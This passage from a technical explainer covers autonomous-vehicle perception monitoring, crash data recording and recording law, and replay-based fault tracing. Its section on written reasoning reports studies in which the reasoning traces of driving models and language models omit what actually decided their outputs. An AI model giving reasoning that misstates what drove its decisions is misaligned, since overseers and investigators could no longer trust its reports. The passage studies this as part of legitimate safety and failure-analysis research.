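Filtering over time helps if the errors are independent. Requiring an alarm on the same object in three consecutive frames would reduce the rate for each object to 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, which leaves one false alarm every 40 seconds. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a cyclist with an odd trailer looks odd in every frame. If the 5% are always the same objects, one of the 20 stays flagged for as long as it is in view. Filtering also delays the alarm, and a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres between the first and third frames.

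Because unfamiliar objects are rare, most alarms can be false even when the system catches most of these objects. Suppose one object in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the system catches 76% of those, as PLUM did with the MS-COCO objects. Among 1,000 objects there would be about 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.76 correct ones, so only 1.5% of alarms would be correct. AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar objects are. Kösel and colleagues also report the precision of the alarms averaged over different thresholds, which does depend on it. For ALOOD, this was 21.5% and 24.7% with the two detectors, even though the AUROC was above 90.

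With a stricter threshold, the system raises fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar objects. Flagging 0.1% of familiar objects would still cause 12 false alarms a minute, and the FPR95 figures above don't show how many unfamiliar objects the system would catch at that setting.

### Do the scores measure unfamiliarity?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better formulas will not fix these scores, because the scores don't measure whether an object comes from outside the training distribution. Softmax confidence and energy measure how uncertain a network is about which known label to choose. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances measure how unusual its features are.

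In their simplest experiment, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network didn't need any feature that separates dogs from cats to tell those three categories apart, so the dogs' features were almost identical to the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much information about unfamiliarity the features contain. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a vehicle would not have the unfamiliar examples in advance. The classifier still made errors on the harder test sets. Even with features from the largest model they tried, which was pretrained on internet images, its AUROC on a hard test set was more than 5 points below a perfect 100. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a non-linear method such as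 nearest-neighbour distance might use information that a linear classifier misses.

Irrelevant features caused a larger loss. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but a selection that helped on one test set harmed detection on others. Engineers therefore can't choose the directions in advance without knowing what the vehicle will meet.

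Scores based on label uncertainty can flag familiar images as unfamiliar and accept unfamiliar images as familiar. Photographs that contain objects from several known categories are familiar but have uncertain labels, and these scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 models, logit-based scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images as familiar at the usual threshold. Ensembles have a similar problem, because with enough familiar data all their models would agree, even though unfamiliar objects would still exist.

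Li and colleagues are just as critical of training with outliers, known as outlier exposure. In their test on small photographs, it improved detection of most new categories but cut accuracy by more than 10% when familiar categories appeared in altered conditions. A vehicle trained this way might flag more strange objects but recognise fewer bicycles in fog. They also tested an extra category for unfamiliar objects on a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unfamiliar examples. The network then flagged bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

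Ilyas and colleagues provide the best available answer to that last point. Two kinds of outlier did not generalise, but ninety generalised reasonably well, at least to obstacles on a road.

Other work partly answers this objection and partly supports it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one widely used test included a category from the training data in its "unfamiliar" set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to 0.911. Some poor results therefore come from faulty tests, but Li and colleagues used a different set of tests, and the paper describes its findings as compatible with theirs.

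Lee and Kang (2026), two of PLUM's three designers, found the reverse problem, results that are too good. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* examines scores that researchers tune with examples of unfamiliar images. Researchers usually test these scores on images held back from the same collection, but Lee and Kang held back the entire collection. On a test with 100 familiar categories, one tuned score's AUROC fell from 94.5 to 74.7, below the 80.8 of an untuned score, because it had mostly learned to recognise the collection. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation collection caused no such inflation, and simple scores kept their modest but real performance.

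A score can still be useful even if it doesn't measure novelty itself. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a study of brain recordings, recommends using a score from a model of the training data to flag unfamiliar inputs, and softmax confidence to flag doubtful labels among the rest. In that study, softmax confidence predicted errors except at very high values, which is the range where a confidently mislabelled scooter would fall.

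The objection is correct that none of these scores can guarantee that an unflagged object is familiar, and they are least reliable on objects that resemble a known category. But an alarm that catches three quarters of unfamiliar objects is still useful if the vehicle can handle the false alarms.

### Predicting errors instead

A vehicle may not need to detect whether an object is unfamiliar if it can detect when its object detector is probably wrong. An unfamiliar scooter is harmless if the vehicle locates it correctly and predicts a sensible path for it, but failing to detect an ordinary cyclist in glare is dangerous. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes this separate line of work, called failure prediction. Some failure prediction methods train a small extra network on the main network's activations to estimate whether an output is correct.

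To build such a monitor for a detector, engineers could run the detector on labelled scenes it was not trained on, mark each output right or wrong, and train the monitor to predict the mark from the detector's activations. The scenes would have to be new because a detector makes few errors on its training data. If engineers also marked the regions where the detector missed an object, the monitor could learn to flag these misses, which box scores cannot do because a missed object has no box.

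*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs did worse at predicting a model's errors. It also notes that some monitors rely on explanations of each output, which take a lot of computation for every input. The paper proposes making failure detection part of the main network's training.

SAFE, one of the methods that Lee and colleagues compared with PLUM, shows that a small network can get useful information from a detector's activations. It leaves the detector unchanged and trains the extra network to distinguish the activations produced by ordinary images from those produced by deliberately disturbed ones. On BDD100K, its AUROCs were 92.0 and 95.3, slightly below PLUM's, and it missed almost exactly the same share of unfamiliar objects at the usual threshold. SAFE is designed to detect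 unfamiliar objects rather than errors, but a failure monitor would use the same kind of evidence.

A monitor of either kind is itself a network trained on examples. It learns to detect the kinds of failure in its training data, and it may classify the activations from a new kind of failure as normal.

### After an alarm

The right response depends on what is unfamiliar. An ADS has an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which its developers intend it to drive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a trained model covers this domain only approximately. A mobility scooter on a dry city street is inside the domain but may be outside what the model learned, and the vehicle can continue more cautiously. Heavy smoke may put the whole scene outside the domain, in which case the vehicle should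 look for a safe place to stop. The paper also describes inputs that the model should cover but gets wrong. An OOD score may not flag these errors.

Slowing down is the simplest response because it doesn't require the system to work out what the object is. Braking at a steady 3 metres per second squared, a car needs 67 metres to stop from 20 metres per second but only 38 metres from 15. An early, gentle slowdown also does little harm if the alarm is false, but if the car brakes hard, a car behind may not stop in time. Uber delayed emergency braking by one second because of false alarms, and the Tempe crash showed how dangerous such a delay can be.

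The system can also stop relying on the label and treat the object as an obstacle. Uber's software assumed that anything labelled "other" would stay still, which was a mistake in Tempe. It would be safer to keep the object's track and allow for movement in any direction. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, an object can move 4.5 metres in three seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. A planner that allowed for this around every flagged object would often have no clear path, so it needs the measured speed and direction to narrow the possibilities.

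Asking a remote operator works only if the vehicle has time to wait for an answer. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 200 metres in the ten seconds an operator might take to look at the images and reply. So the vehicle has to slow or stop first, as the Zoox robotaxi had done before an operator guided it back out of the smoke. People also make mistakes, as when a remote worker gave a robotaxi the wrong answer about a school bus. Stopping is itself risky in a fast lane or in front of a fire engine, and a system that stopped and asked at every false alarm would make little progress.

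## What has to be recorded to reconstruct a failure?

A record of a car's speed is enough to show that it did not brake for a mobility scooter. To find out why, an engineer also needs the software's output for the scooter, the images and lidar points used to produce that output, and the exact version of the network that was running. Some questions can never be answered if the vehicle stores too little, but storing everything produces terabytes of data an hour.

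### Layers of evidence

The most basic crash record covers the vehicle's motion, including its speed, acceleration, steering and braking. The record should store the software's commands separately from the vehicle's physical response. Otherwise, investigators can't distinguish a planner that never requested braking from brakes that responded late. Motion data is also easy to misread on its own, as when the Tempe car slowed for a planned turn.

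The object list contains each object's position, size, speed, label and track. Without it, an investigator can't tell a perception error from a planning error, which is why Waymo's report on the construction zones leaves both possibilities open. The list is much more useful if it includes the confidence for every category. The published Tempe timeline omits these confidences, so readers can't distinguish a near tie between two categories from a confident error. Logits are better still, because an engineer can use them after the crash to compute an energy score, which can't be computed from softmax confidences.

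The step at which the software saves the list also matters. Suppose the detector scored the scooter at 0.34 and a threshold of 0.35 removed it. A list saved after the threshold would omit the scooter, just as it would if the detector had never drawn a box. Engineers need to tell these two failures apart because raising the threshold could have caused only the first.

Even a complete object list contains only what the detector found. If the detector missed a person lying on the road, the list looks the same as it would for an empty road. An investigator needs the camera images, lidar points and radar returns to discover that anyone was there. Engineers can also use this data for replay, running the recording through the software again.

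Sensor data is hard to use without accurate timestamps and calibration data, which gives the measured position and angle of each sensor on the vehicle. At 20 metres per second, a clock error of 50 milliseconds misplaces the car by a metre. A camera angle that is wrong by one degree shifts an object 60 metres away by about a metre, which is more than the width of a person. With either error, the lidar points from a pedestrian could appear on the road beside her in the camera image. Without the original calibration, an investigator could not tell whether the vehicle had misaligned the sensor data or the error came from the reconstruction.

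It is also useful to record when each frame arrived and when the software finished processing it. Otherwise, a correct label that came out 300 milliseconds late might appear to be on time in a log sorted by image time.

The record must include the versions of the software, network weights and map, because they determine what the system would have done with a given input. Companies update whole fleets at once, so a car may be running different weights by the time anyone examines it. The vehicle needs to store only an identifier for each version, as long as the manufacturer keeps the files. The record must also include the settings, because the same weights can produce different results with a threshold of 0.2 than with 0.35. Without the map version, an investigator could not have found that Cruise's map showed the edge of the lane incorrectly.

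Activations are the most internal data to record. They can show that an object was unusual even when the system labelled it confidently, as with the giraffe labelled a horse. They take a lot of storage, but engineers can often recover them from other records.

### How much data each layer produces

The rate is the number of values multiplied by their size and by how often the system produces them. The table is based on eight colour cameras with one byte per pixel for each of red, green and blue, and a feature map with 256 values at each point of a 200 by 200 grid.

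| Record | Calculation | Rate | Thirty seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object list | 100 objects × 200 bytes × 10 per second | 0.2 MB/s | 6 MB |
| One feature map | 256 × 200 × 200 values × 2 bytes × 10 per second | 205 MB/s | 6.1 GB |
| Eight cameras, uncompressed | 8 × 1920 × 1080 pixels × 3 bytes × 30 per second | 1.5 GB/s | 45 GB |

The cameras produce about 5.4 terabytes of data an hour, while the object list takes up 0.72 gigabytes. One feature map takes up less space than the camera data, but a network has many layers, and eight maps of this size would take up more.

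Some of the most useful internal data takes little storage. Recording ten four-byte logits for each of 100 objects, ten times a second, takes 0.04 MB/s, so a manufacturer saves very little space by storing only the labels. Adding a feature vector of 256 two-byte values for each object takes another 0.5 MB/s. With these vectors and a stored summary of the training features, an engineer could calculate Mahalanobis distances for every detected object after a crash, even if the vehicle had no unfamiliarity alarm.

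Compressing the video to a twentieth of its size would reduce the camera data to 75 MB/s, or 270 gigabytes an hour. But ordinary video compression discards fine detail, and the network on the road processed the original pixels. If a scooter's score was close to a detection threshold of 0.5, the network could detect it in the compressed video after missing it in the original. Engineers could check for this by saving a few uncompressed frames and comparing the network's output on both versions.

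### Buffers and triggers

A vehicle can record at a high rate without keeping everything by using a ring buffer, a block of memory in which new data overwrites the oldest. A trigger, such as an airbag deployment, makes the system copy the buffer to permanent storage and continue recording for a fixed time. Storing the cameras' uncompressed video from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it would take 21 gigabytes.

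A seven-second window would have covered the whole Tempe timeline, which starts 5.6 seconds before impact. It would have missed most of the approach in San Francisco, where Cruise's software first detected the pedestrian about 38 seconds before its car hit her. An investigator with only those seven seconds could not have established that the software had tracked her correctly across the road. Giving each layer its own window would solve this with little extra storage. Ten minutes of object lists takes 120 megabytes, which is less than the space needed for a tenth of a second of uncompressed video.

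The event that triggers a recorder to save data determines which failures leave evidence. A recorder triggered by airbag deployment may miss a car clipping a towed pickup, and one triggered by collisions would have missed the Waymo cars that drove into construction zones without hitting anything. Hard braking, a remote operator's intervention or a sudden disagreement between sensors could also trigger recording. An out-of-distribution (OOD) alarm could be used too, but not if it produces ten false alarms a second.

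All of these triggers require the system to react to something. If a detector confidently labels a scooter as a car and the vehicle happens to pass it safely, no trigger fires and the buffer overwrites the recording of the error. Saving some short recordings at random would catch a few of these cases and let engineers estimate how often they occur.

### Recomputing activations

A network's activations follow from its input and its weights. In the usual notation,

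$$h = f_\theta(x)$$

where $x$ is the input, $\theta$ is the set of weights and $h$ is the resulting activations. If an engineer has the exact input and the exact weights, running the network again produces every layer's activations, including layers nobody thought to record. A network with 100 million weights of two bytes each takes 200 megabytes, and the manufacturer has to keep only one copy for the whole fleet. That is less than one second of a single feature map.

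Engineers need a record of the input the network received, which may differ from what the sensors measured. If the vehicle's computer was overloaded and skipped two camera frames, a rerun that includes them might produce a correct label that the network didn't produce on the road. The log therefore has to identify which frames the software used and how it cropped and scaled them.

If a network combines information over time, engineers also need the data from before the moment they want to reconstruct. Suppose a network uses the last two seconds of data and the recording starts seven seconds before impact. Engineers can then recompute its activations exactly only from five seconds before impact, which would leave out the first two labels in the Tempe timeline. If a network carries its memory forward indefinitely, its activations can depend on data from before the buffer begins, so the vehicle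 would have to save the state of that memory at that point.

Different hardware can also give slightly different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 16-bit arithmetic, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 still gives 2,048. Adding the two ones first gives 2,050. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. The differences are usually far too small to change a label, but they can change it when two categories are almost tied.

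Engineers can check a rerun by comparing its logits with the ones the vehicle stored. If they match, the recomputed activations are probably right. If the rerun gives 0.3 for "bicycle" where the vehicle recorded 2.1, some part of the input or software is different, and engineers have to find the difference before they can explain the misclassification.

### What the law requires

Recording rules developed from the needs of ordinary crash investigation, and most of them cover the vehicle's behaviour better than its perception.

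#### United States

Part 563 of the federal vehicle safety regulations sets the minimum data an event data recorder must store if a manufacturer chooses to install one, such as speed, accelerator position, brake use and the change in speed during the impact. A rule from December 2024 extended the pre-crash record from five seconds at two samples a second to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, initially for vehicles built from September 2027. Neither version covers object labels, camera images or activations.

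A separate NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes in which an ADS or a driver-assistance system was on at the time or shortly before. The company files a form with the circumstances and a written description, but it does not have to attach the sensor data or the classifier's outputs unless NHTSA demands them in an investigation. NHTSA can use the forms to spot a pattern of crashes, but not to determine why a system mislabeled an object. In 2026, NHTSA asked the Office of Management and Budget, which approves federal paperwork, to reinstate its permission to collect these reports for three years, with changes that NHTSA said would reduce the burden and focus on safety-critical information.

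#### United Nations rules

The UN's rule on conventional recorders has similar limits. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, the rule applies to cars and vans and excludes the location, date and time of the event from the recorded data. An investigator with only this record could not tell which part of the map the car was using or whether it was dark.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a framework for automated driving that goes further than earlier rules. According to UN News (2026), vehicles must carry a data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD. The framework consists of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale under a 1958 agreement, and a global technical regulation for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States.

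Neither part immediately changed what cars record. Under the 1958 agreement, at least six months pass between notification and entry into force, so Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in November 2026. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that, for the global regulation, each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, or gives written notice that it cannot.

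Earlier DSSAD designs were mostly logs of events. IEEE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2023), a voluntary engineering standard, describes the stored data as "timestamped flags", which might mark when the system switched on or asked the driver to take over. Engineers can use these flags to tell whether a person or the software was driving, but can learn almost nothing from them about why the software misjudged an object. The UN's guidance, as summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, adds continuous data, including vehicle motion and sensor information, from around a trigger such as a collision.

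Images became part of the negotiations late. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, would make "visual images" mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. The working group on recorders had agreed to the change. The images would preserve some raw evidence, but an image good enough for a person to recognise a pedestrian may not be good enough for engineers to rerun the network on it.

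Governments also discussed recording object labels. A February 2026 proposal from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026), concerns "detected objects" and the precision of recorded values. The proposal might not become a requirement, and a list of detected objects could still omit the system's confidence in each label. The summaries of the guidance and the proposals do not mention logits, weights or activations.

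How much data vehicles should have to record is disputed. CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that requiring excessive or non-essential data would raise the cost of cloud storage. Suppliers have an interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable for continuous video. It is much weaker for labels and logits, which together take about a quarter of a megabyte per second.

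Recorded data may matter more under this framework than under a traditional vehicle rule. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft requires an automated driving system to detect and respond to relevant objects but sets no numerical performance limits. Regulators will therefore depend heavily on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring vehicles once they are on the road.

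#### China

China has a national standard for these recorders, *GB 44497-2024*, titled "Intelligent and connected vehicle – Data storage system for automated driving". The prefix GB, without "/T", marks it as mandatory. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and a standards seller's database still listed it as valid in April. The fact that it covers recorders does not establish how much of the perception system's output a car must keep, because these systems can store anything from flags to video.

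### Who can get at the data: Benavides v. Tesla

Manufacturers often control who can obtain the recordings needed to reconstruct a failure. A clear example involves Tesla's Autopilot, which is a driver-assistance system rather than an ADS, so the driver remained responsible for watching the road.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

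The plaintiffs claimed that Tesla had hidden or lost video and data recorded in the seconds before the crash. They hired a forensic data expert, who recovered evidence that the video and data existed, according to *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, a news report reposted in Value the Markets. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there.

The electric-vehicle news site Electrek gives more detail from the trial record in *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame in Autopilot crash* (2025). Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a package of video and vehicle data to Tesla's servers and then deleted its own copy. Traces on the car's Autopilot computer showed that the package had existed. By Electrek's account, the data indicated that Autopilot was steering, that McGee had not braked or steered to override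 it, and that the car had not alerted him to take over immediately.

Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, arguing that he overrode the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The two accounts are compatible, because a driver can press the accelerator without braking or steering, which is a good reason to record each pedal and the steering separately. Establishing how the software had labelled the SUV or the people beside it would also require the object list.

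In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The verdict concerned responsibility for the crash and was not a finding that Tesla deliberately concealed the data.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request to change the trial's outcome, and the company appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September, the plaintiffs argued that the jury had enough evidence of defects and of misleading claims about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Curley (2026) reported in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that Tesla was urging the court to set the verdict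 aside, arguing that the driver's recklessness had caused the crash. The appeal was still undecided then.

Under the UN's draft guidance, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, DSSAD data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data is on the vehicle or elsewhere. An investigator would then not need to take a chip apart to read it. But the interface gives access only to the required data, and a manufacturer could still hold a much more detailed recording on its servers. If the car kept a list of its uploads, with a digital fingerprint of each file, outsiders could at least find out that the recording existed and check that a copy was unaltered.

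### When there is no object label

An end-to-end model can turn sensor data directly into a planned path without ever producing the label "pedestrian". Engineers then have no label to record and no obvious point at which the classification went wrong.

The inputs, weights and planned path remain available. If the model considers several paths, the vehicle can store all of them with their scores. Ten paths of 50 points, with three four-byte numbers per point, take only 0.06 MB/s at ten updates a second. An engineer could then find out whether the model considered a path around the scooter and, if so, how much lower it scored than the chosen path.

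Regulators are still working out how to handle end-to-end systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2025) lists a European Commission proposal on recording for these systems. In a later summary of government and industry views, published by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan reported broad agreement that Regulation No. 185 generally applies to end-to-end systems and that explaining failures is important. Japan proposed further work on explainability as a basis for finding root causes. That work could lead to amendments or new guidance.

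#### Auxiliary outputs

Developers can add auxiliary outputs to the network, which turn its internal features into boxes, lane lines or a map of occupied space. Waymo's newer models still represent objects explicitly, partly so that engineers can check the model's object detections. Recording these outputs takes about as much storage as recording an ordinary object list. If the vehicle doesn't produce them while driving, engineers can produce them afterwards by recomputing the activations, as long as they have kept the network's weights.

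These outputs are easy to over-interpret. In a modular system, the planner uses the detector's boxes. In many end-to-end designs, the planner and the auxiliary detector both use the shared features $h$, but neither uses the other's output:

$$\text{boxes} = g(h), \qquad \text{path} = \pi(h)$$

Here $g$ is the auxiliary detector and $\pi$ is the planner. If the detector draws a "pedestrian" box and the car drives on, the shared features evidently contained information about a pedestrian that the planner may not have used. The planner may also have had enough information to avoid a pedestrian the detector missed. An auxiliary label is therefore evidence about the features, and engineers need a further test to establish what caused the car's path.

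#### Written reasoning

Some driving models also write a short explanation, or reasoning trace, before they choose a path. Waymo's research model EMMA, described in *EMMA: End-to-End Multimodal Model for Autonomous Driving* (2024), can describe the scene, list the critical objects with their positions and behavior, and state a driving decision. Training it to do so improved its planning by 6.7%. A trace takes a few hundred bytes, and an investigator can read it without special tools.

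The improvement shows that the training was useful, but it does not establish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. For example, a model might output "slowing for the cyclist", which matches the car's action, when it is responding to the brake lights of the car ahead.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether vision-language models trained to drive use their written reasoning to plan a path. Removing the reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. The models seem to have based their paths mostly on the motion and route information, even though their explanations were about the scene. Other training methods may connect the reasoning more closely to the path, so this result does not show that written reasoning is unfaithful in every driving model.

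NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) tried to strengthen that connection by rewarding its model during training when the written reasoning matched the path, which raised measured consistency by 37%. The reward reduces contradictions such as reasoning about stopping followed by a path that continues. But the false explanation about the cyclist would also receive the reward, because the car did slow down.

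A language model's reasoning trace can read fluently and still omit the information that decided its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When adding the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In those cases, the trace included the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. These percentages come from early-2025 models answering text questions and do not carry over to a car.

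Engineers can still use a trace to decide what to test. If a cyclist appears in the trace where the video shows a mobility scooter, an engineer can replace the scooter in the recording with empty road and run the model again. If the planned path stays the same, the supposed cyclist probably did not determine the path.

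## How do engineers find the component that failed and test a suspected cause?

Suppose an ADS hits a person on a mobility scooter, and its log contains the sensor data and the output of every stage. The detector drew a box in the right place but labelled the scooter "vehicle". The path predictor then predicted that the scooter would follow the lane, and the planner did not brake. Engineers can test in four steps whether the label caused the crash.

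1. They replay the recorded data through the original software and check that it gives the same label, path and plan as it did on the road.
2. They follow the outputs from the sensors towards the brakes until they find a wrong one, in this case the label.
3. They replace it with "pedestrian", the closest of the available categories, and leave the position, size and speed as they were.
4. They run the later stages again. If the planner now brakes in time, the crash depended on the wrong label. If it still does not brake, there is another fault further along.

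A log of the messages between components makes it easier to test a suspected cause. *DriveFuzz* (2022), a tool that searches for crashes in simulation, records all the messages and replays them to reproduce a fault. With such a log, an engineer can correct one label and start the rerun at the path predictor, without running the detector again.

Deciding that an output is wrong takes judgement. The video clearly shows that the scooter is not a car, but a predicted path that was reasonable at the time may turn out wrong because the rider suddenly turned round. The first wrong output may also be harmless. In Tempe, the first wrong output was the radar's "vehicle" label, which the lidar replaced while the car was still about 100 metres away.

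In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) use the Tempe crash to show what an investigator can learn from a log without a rerun. The software evidently detected the woman, and the car followed its planned path, so there is little reason to suspect the controls. But an investigator cannot tell from the log whether the path predictor was at fault or only received bad labels. The researchers suggest asking what would have happened with a correct label, or with a correct predicted path, although they did not run either test on the Tempe data.

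### Why a rerun may not match the road

The components of an ADS run at the same time and exchange messages, so the result can depend on which message arrives first. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planner that issues a command every 20 milliseconds, using the latest objects from a detector. In one run, the command at 40 milliseconds uses objects from the third camera image. In another, the detector takes slightly longer, so the same command uses objects from the second image. If using the older image causes a fault, the fault may not recur when an engineer repeats the test.

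Messages can also arrive out of order. *Xronos* (2022) reports that this happened in Autoware.Auto, a driving system built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), and more often when the system was under load. A crowded street could put a load on a vehicle's system that an engineer's workstation might never reproduce.

In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a program that estimates a vehicle's movement from lidar data. They replayed the same recorded drive 100 times on each of several processors, using ordinary ROS 2. One processor gave the same result every time, two gave results that varied considerably, and a fourth was too slow for the program to work. They then ran all the components in a single process, in a fixed order, and moved the clock forward only when every component had finished. With this setup, all runs on all the processors gave the same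 result.

A replay can give the same result every time and still differ from what happened on the road. If the crash happened because a detection arrived 30 milliseconds late, a replay with no delays will avoid the crash every time. Sagmeister and colleagues let engineers add a chosen delay to each message, so an engineer who has the vehicle's timestamps can reproduce the late detection. Huang and colleagues make each component read its inputs and write its outputs at fixed times, however long the calculation takes. This would make a vehicle's drive easier to replay, because small variations in computing time would no longer change which image the planner used.

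The rounding differences between computers are mostly harmless. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small classifier twice on the same chip, changing only the software library that did the arithmetic. The outputs differed slightly for all 1,000 test images, but no labels changed. When they stored the network's numbers as 8-bit integers, the outputs were identical with both libraries and on all four devices tested.

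A tiny difference can matter more in a detector because it sorts boxes by score before removing overlapping ones. In a small exploratory study, *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, Li (2025) found that differences of no more than 0.00001 changed the order of the boxes and therefore which ones the detector kept. A fixed rule for ordering tied boxes solved the problem.

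Engineers may also unknowingly replay different software from what they intended. In one of Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's experiments, the system accepted a request for one arithmetic library but silently used the other. They noticed only because they had recorded which library each run used. More detailed logging may also slow the software and change its timing, even if nothing else differs from the vehicle's version.

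### When the car would have moved differently

Replay has a more basic limit. Once altered software makes the car act differently, the recording no longer shows the drive that software would have produced. Suppose the new version starts to brake four seconds before the recorded impact, at 3 metres per second squared. The car would be 1.5 metres behind its recorded position after one second and 6 metres behind after two. The recorded images still come from the old position, so by then they show the pedestrian 6 metres too close. Other people might also have acted differently, for example by stepping back when they saw the car slow down.

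Engineers accept this error in some tests. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts a failure when a planned path would bring the car too close to another road user within the next few seconds. The other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. This approximation is reasonable for a second or two but gets worse with time.

For anything longer, engineers need a simulator that generates new sensor data as the car moves, but simulators are not perfectly repeatable either. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, were potentially flaky. A flaky test can pass one run and fail the next with nothing changed.

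A single successful rerun is weak evidence that a repair works. If the original software crashes in half of its simulated runs, a repair that does nothing still has an even chance of avoiding the crash once. Its chance of avoiding the crash five times in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) averaged about 13 minutes, so five runs would take over an hour.

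### An automated search for the faulty component

Wan and colleagues automated the replace-and-rerun procedure in simulation. A simulator has the true position, speed and future path of everything in the scene, so it can replace the outputs of perception, prediction or localization (which estimates the car's own position) with perfect ones. It imitates perfect control by moving the car exactly along the planned path. It can't replace the planner in the same way because nobody has a perfect planner.

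The method therefore tests planning by replacing every other component with its perfect version and running the scenario again. If the car still crashes, the method attributes the crash to planning and looks for the first planned path that breaks a driving rule. If the car no longer crashes, the method replaces the other components one at a time, in the order perception, prediction, control and localization, and stops at the first one whose replacement prevents the crash.

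It then looks for a single message from that component. For every component except planning, this is the last one at which a correction could still have helped:

$$k^{*} = \max\{\,k : \text{correct outputs from message } k \text{ onwards prevent the crash}\,\}$$

Suppose perception produced 600 messages. Correcting every message from 300 onwards prevents the crash, but correcting only those from 450 onwards does not. So $k^{*}$, the latest starting point that still prevents the crash, lies between 300 and 449. Halving the range each time takes about ten reruns, compared with up to 600 to try every message. The search assumes that starting the correction earlier works at least as well as starting it later.

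The message it finds marks the last chance to avoid the crash, which may come long after the error began. In Tempe, a correct label a second or two after the first wrong one could probably still have prevented the collision.

No two runs match exactly, so the method groups messages by the car's position, speed and acceleration rather than by message number. It treats messages from nearly the same state as equivalent.

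#### What the tests covered

The researchers tested the method on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They reconstructed eight real bugs, seven in planning and one in perception, and the method identified the right component and message for all of them. It took 17.2 minutes for the perception bug and less than four for each planning bug. An experienced member of the team might need half a day or more to understand one drive by hand.

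Eight bugs is a small sample, so the researchers also inserted faults into each component's outputs, such as a missed object or a wrong speed. The method found the right component every time. For one control fault it picked the wrong message, though that message was less than a second from a faulty one. These are strong results, but the inserted perception faults were all missed objects or errors in position, size or speed. None was a wrong category, so the tests give little evidence of how well the method would trace a mislabelled scooter.

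#### Where the method could mislead

Engineers can correctly attribute a crash to planning by elimination only if the crash was avoidable. Suppose no planner could have stopped in time for the woman who landed in front of the Cruise car. A simulation of that crash would still end in a collision even if every component except planning worked perfectly, and engineers using this method would wrongly blame planning.

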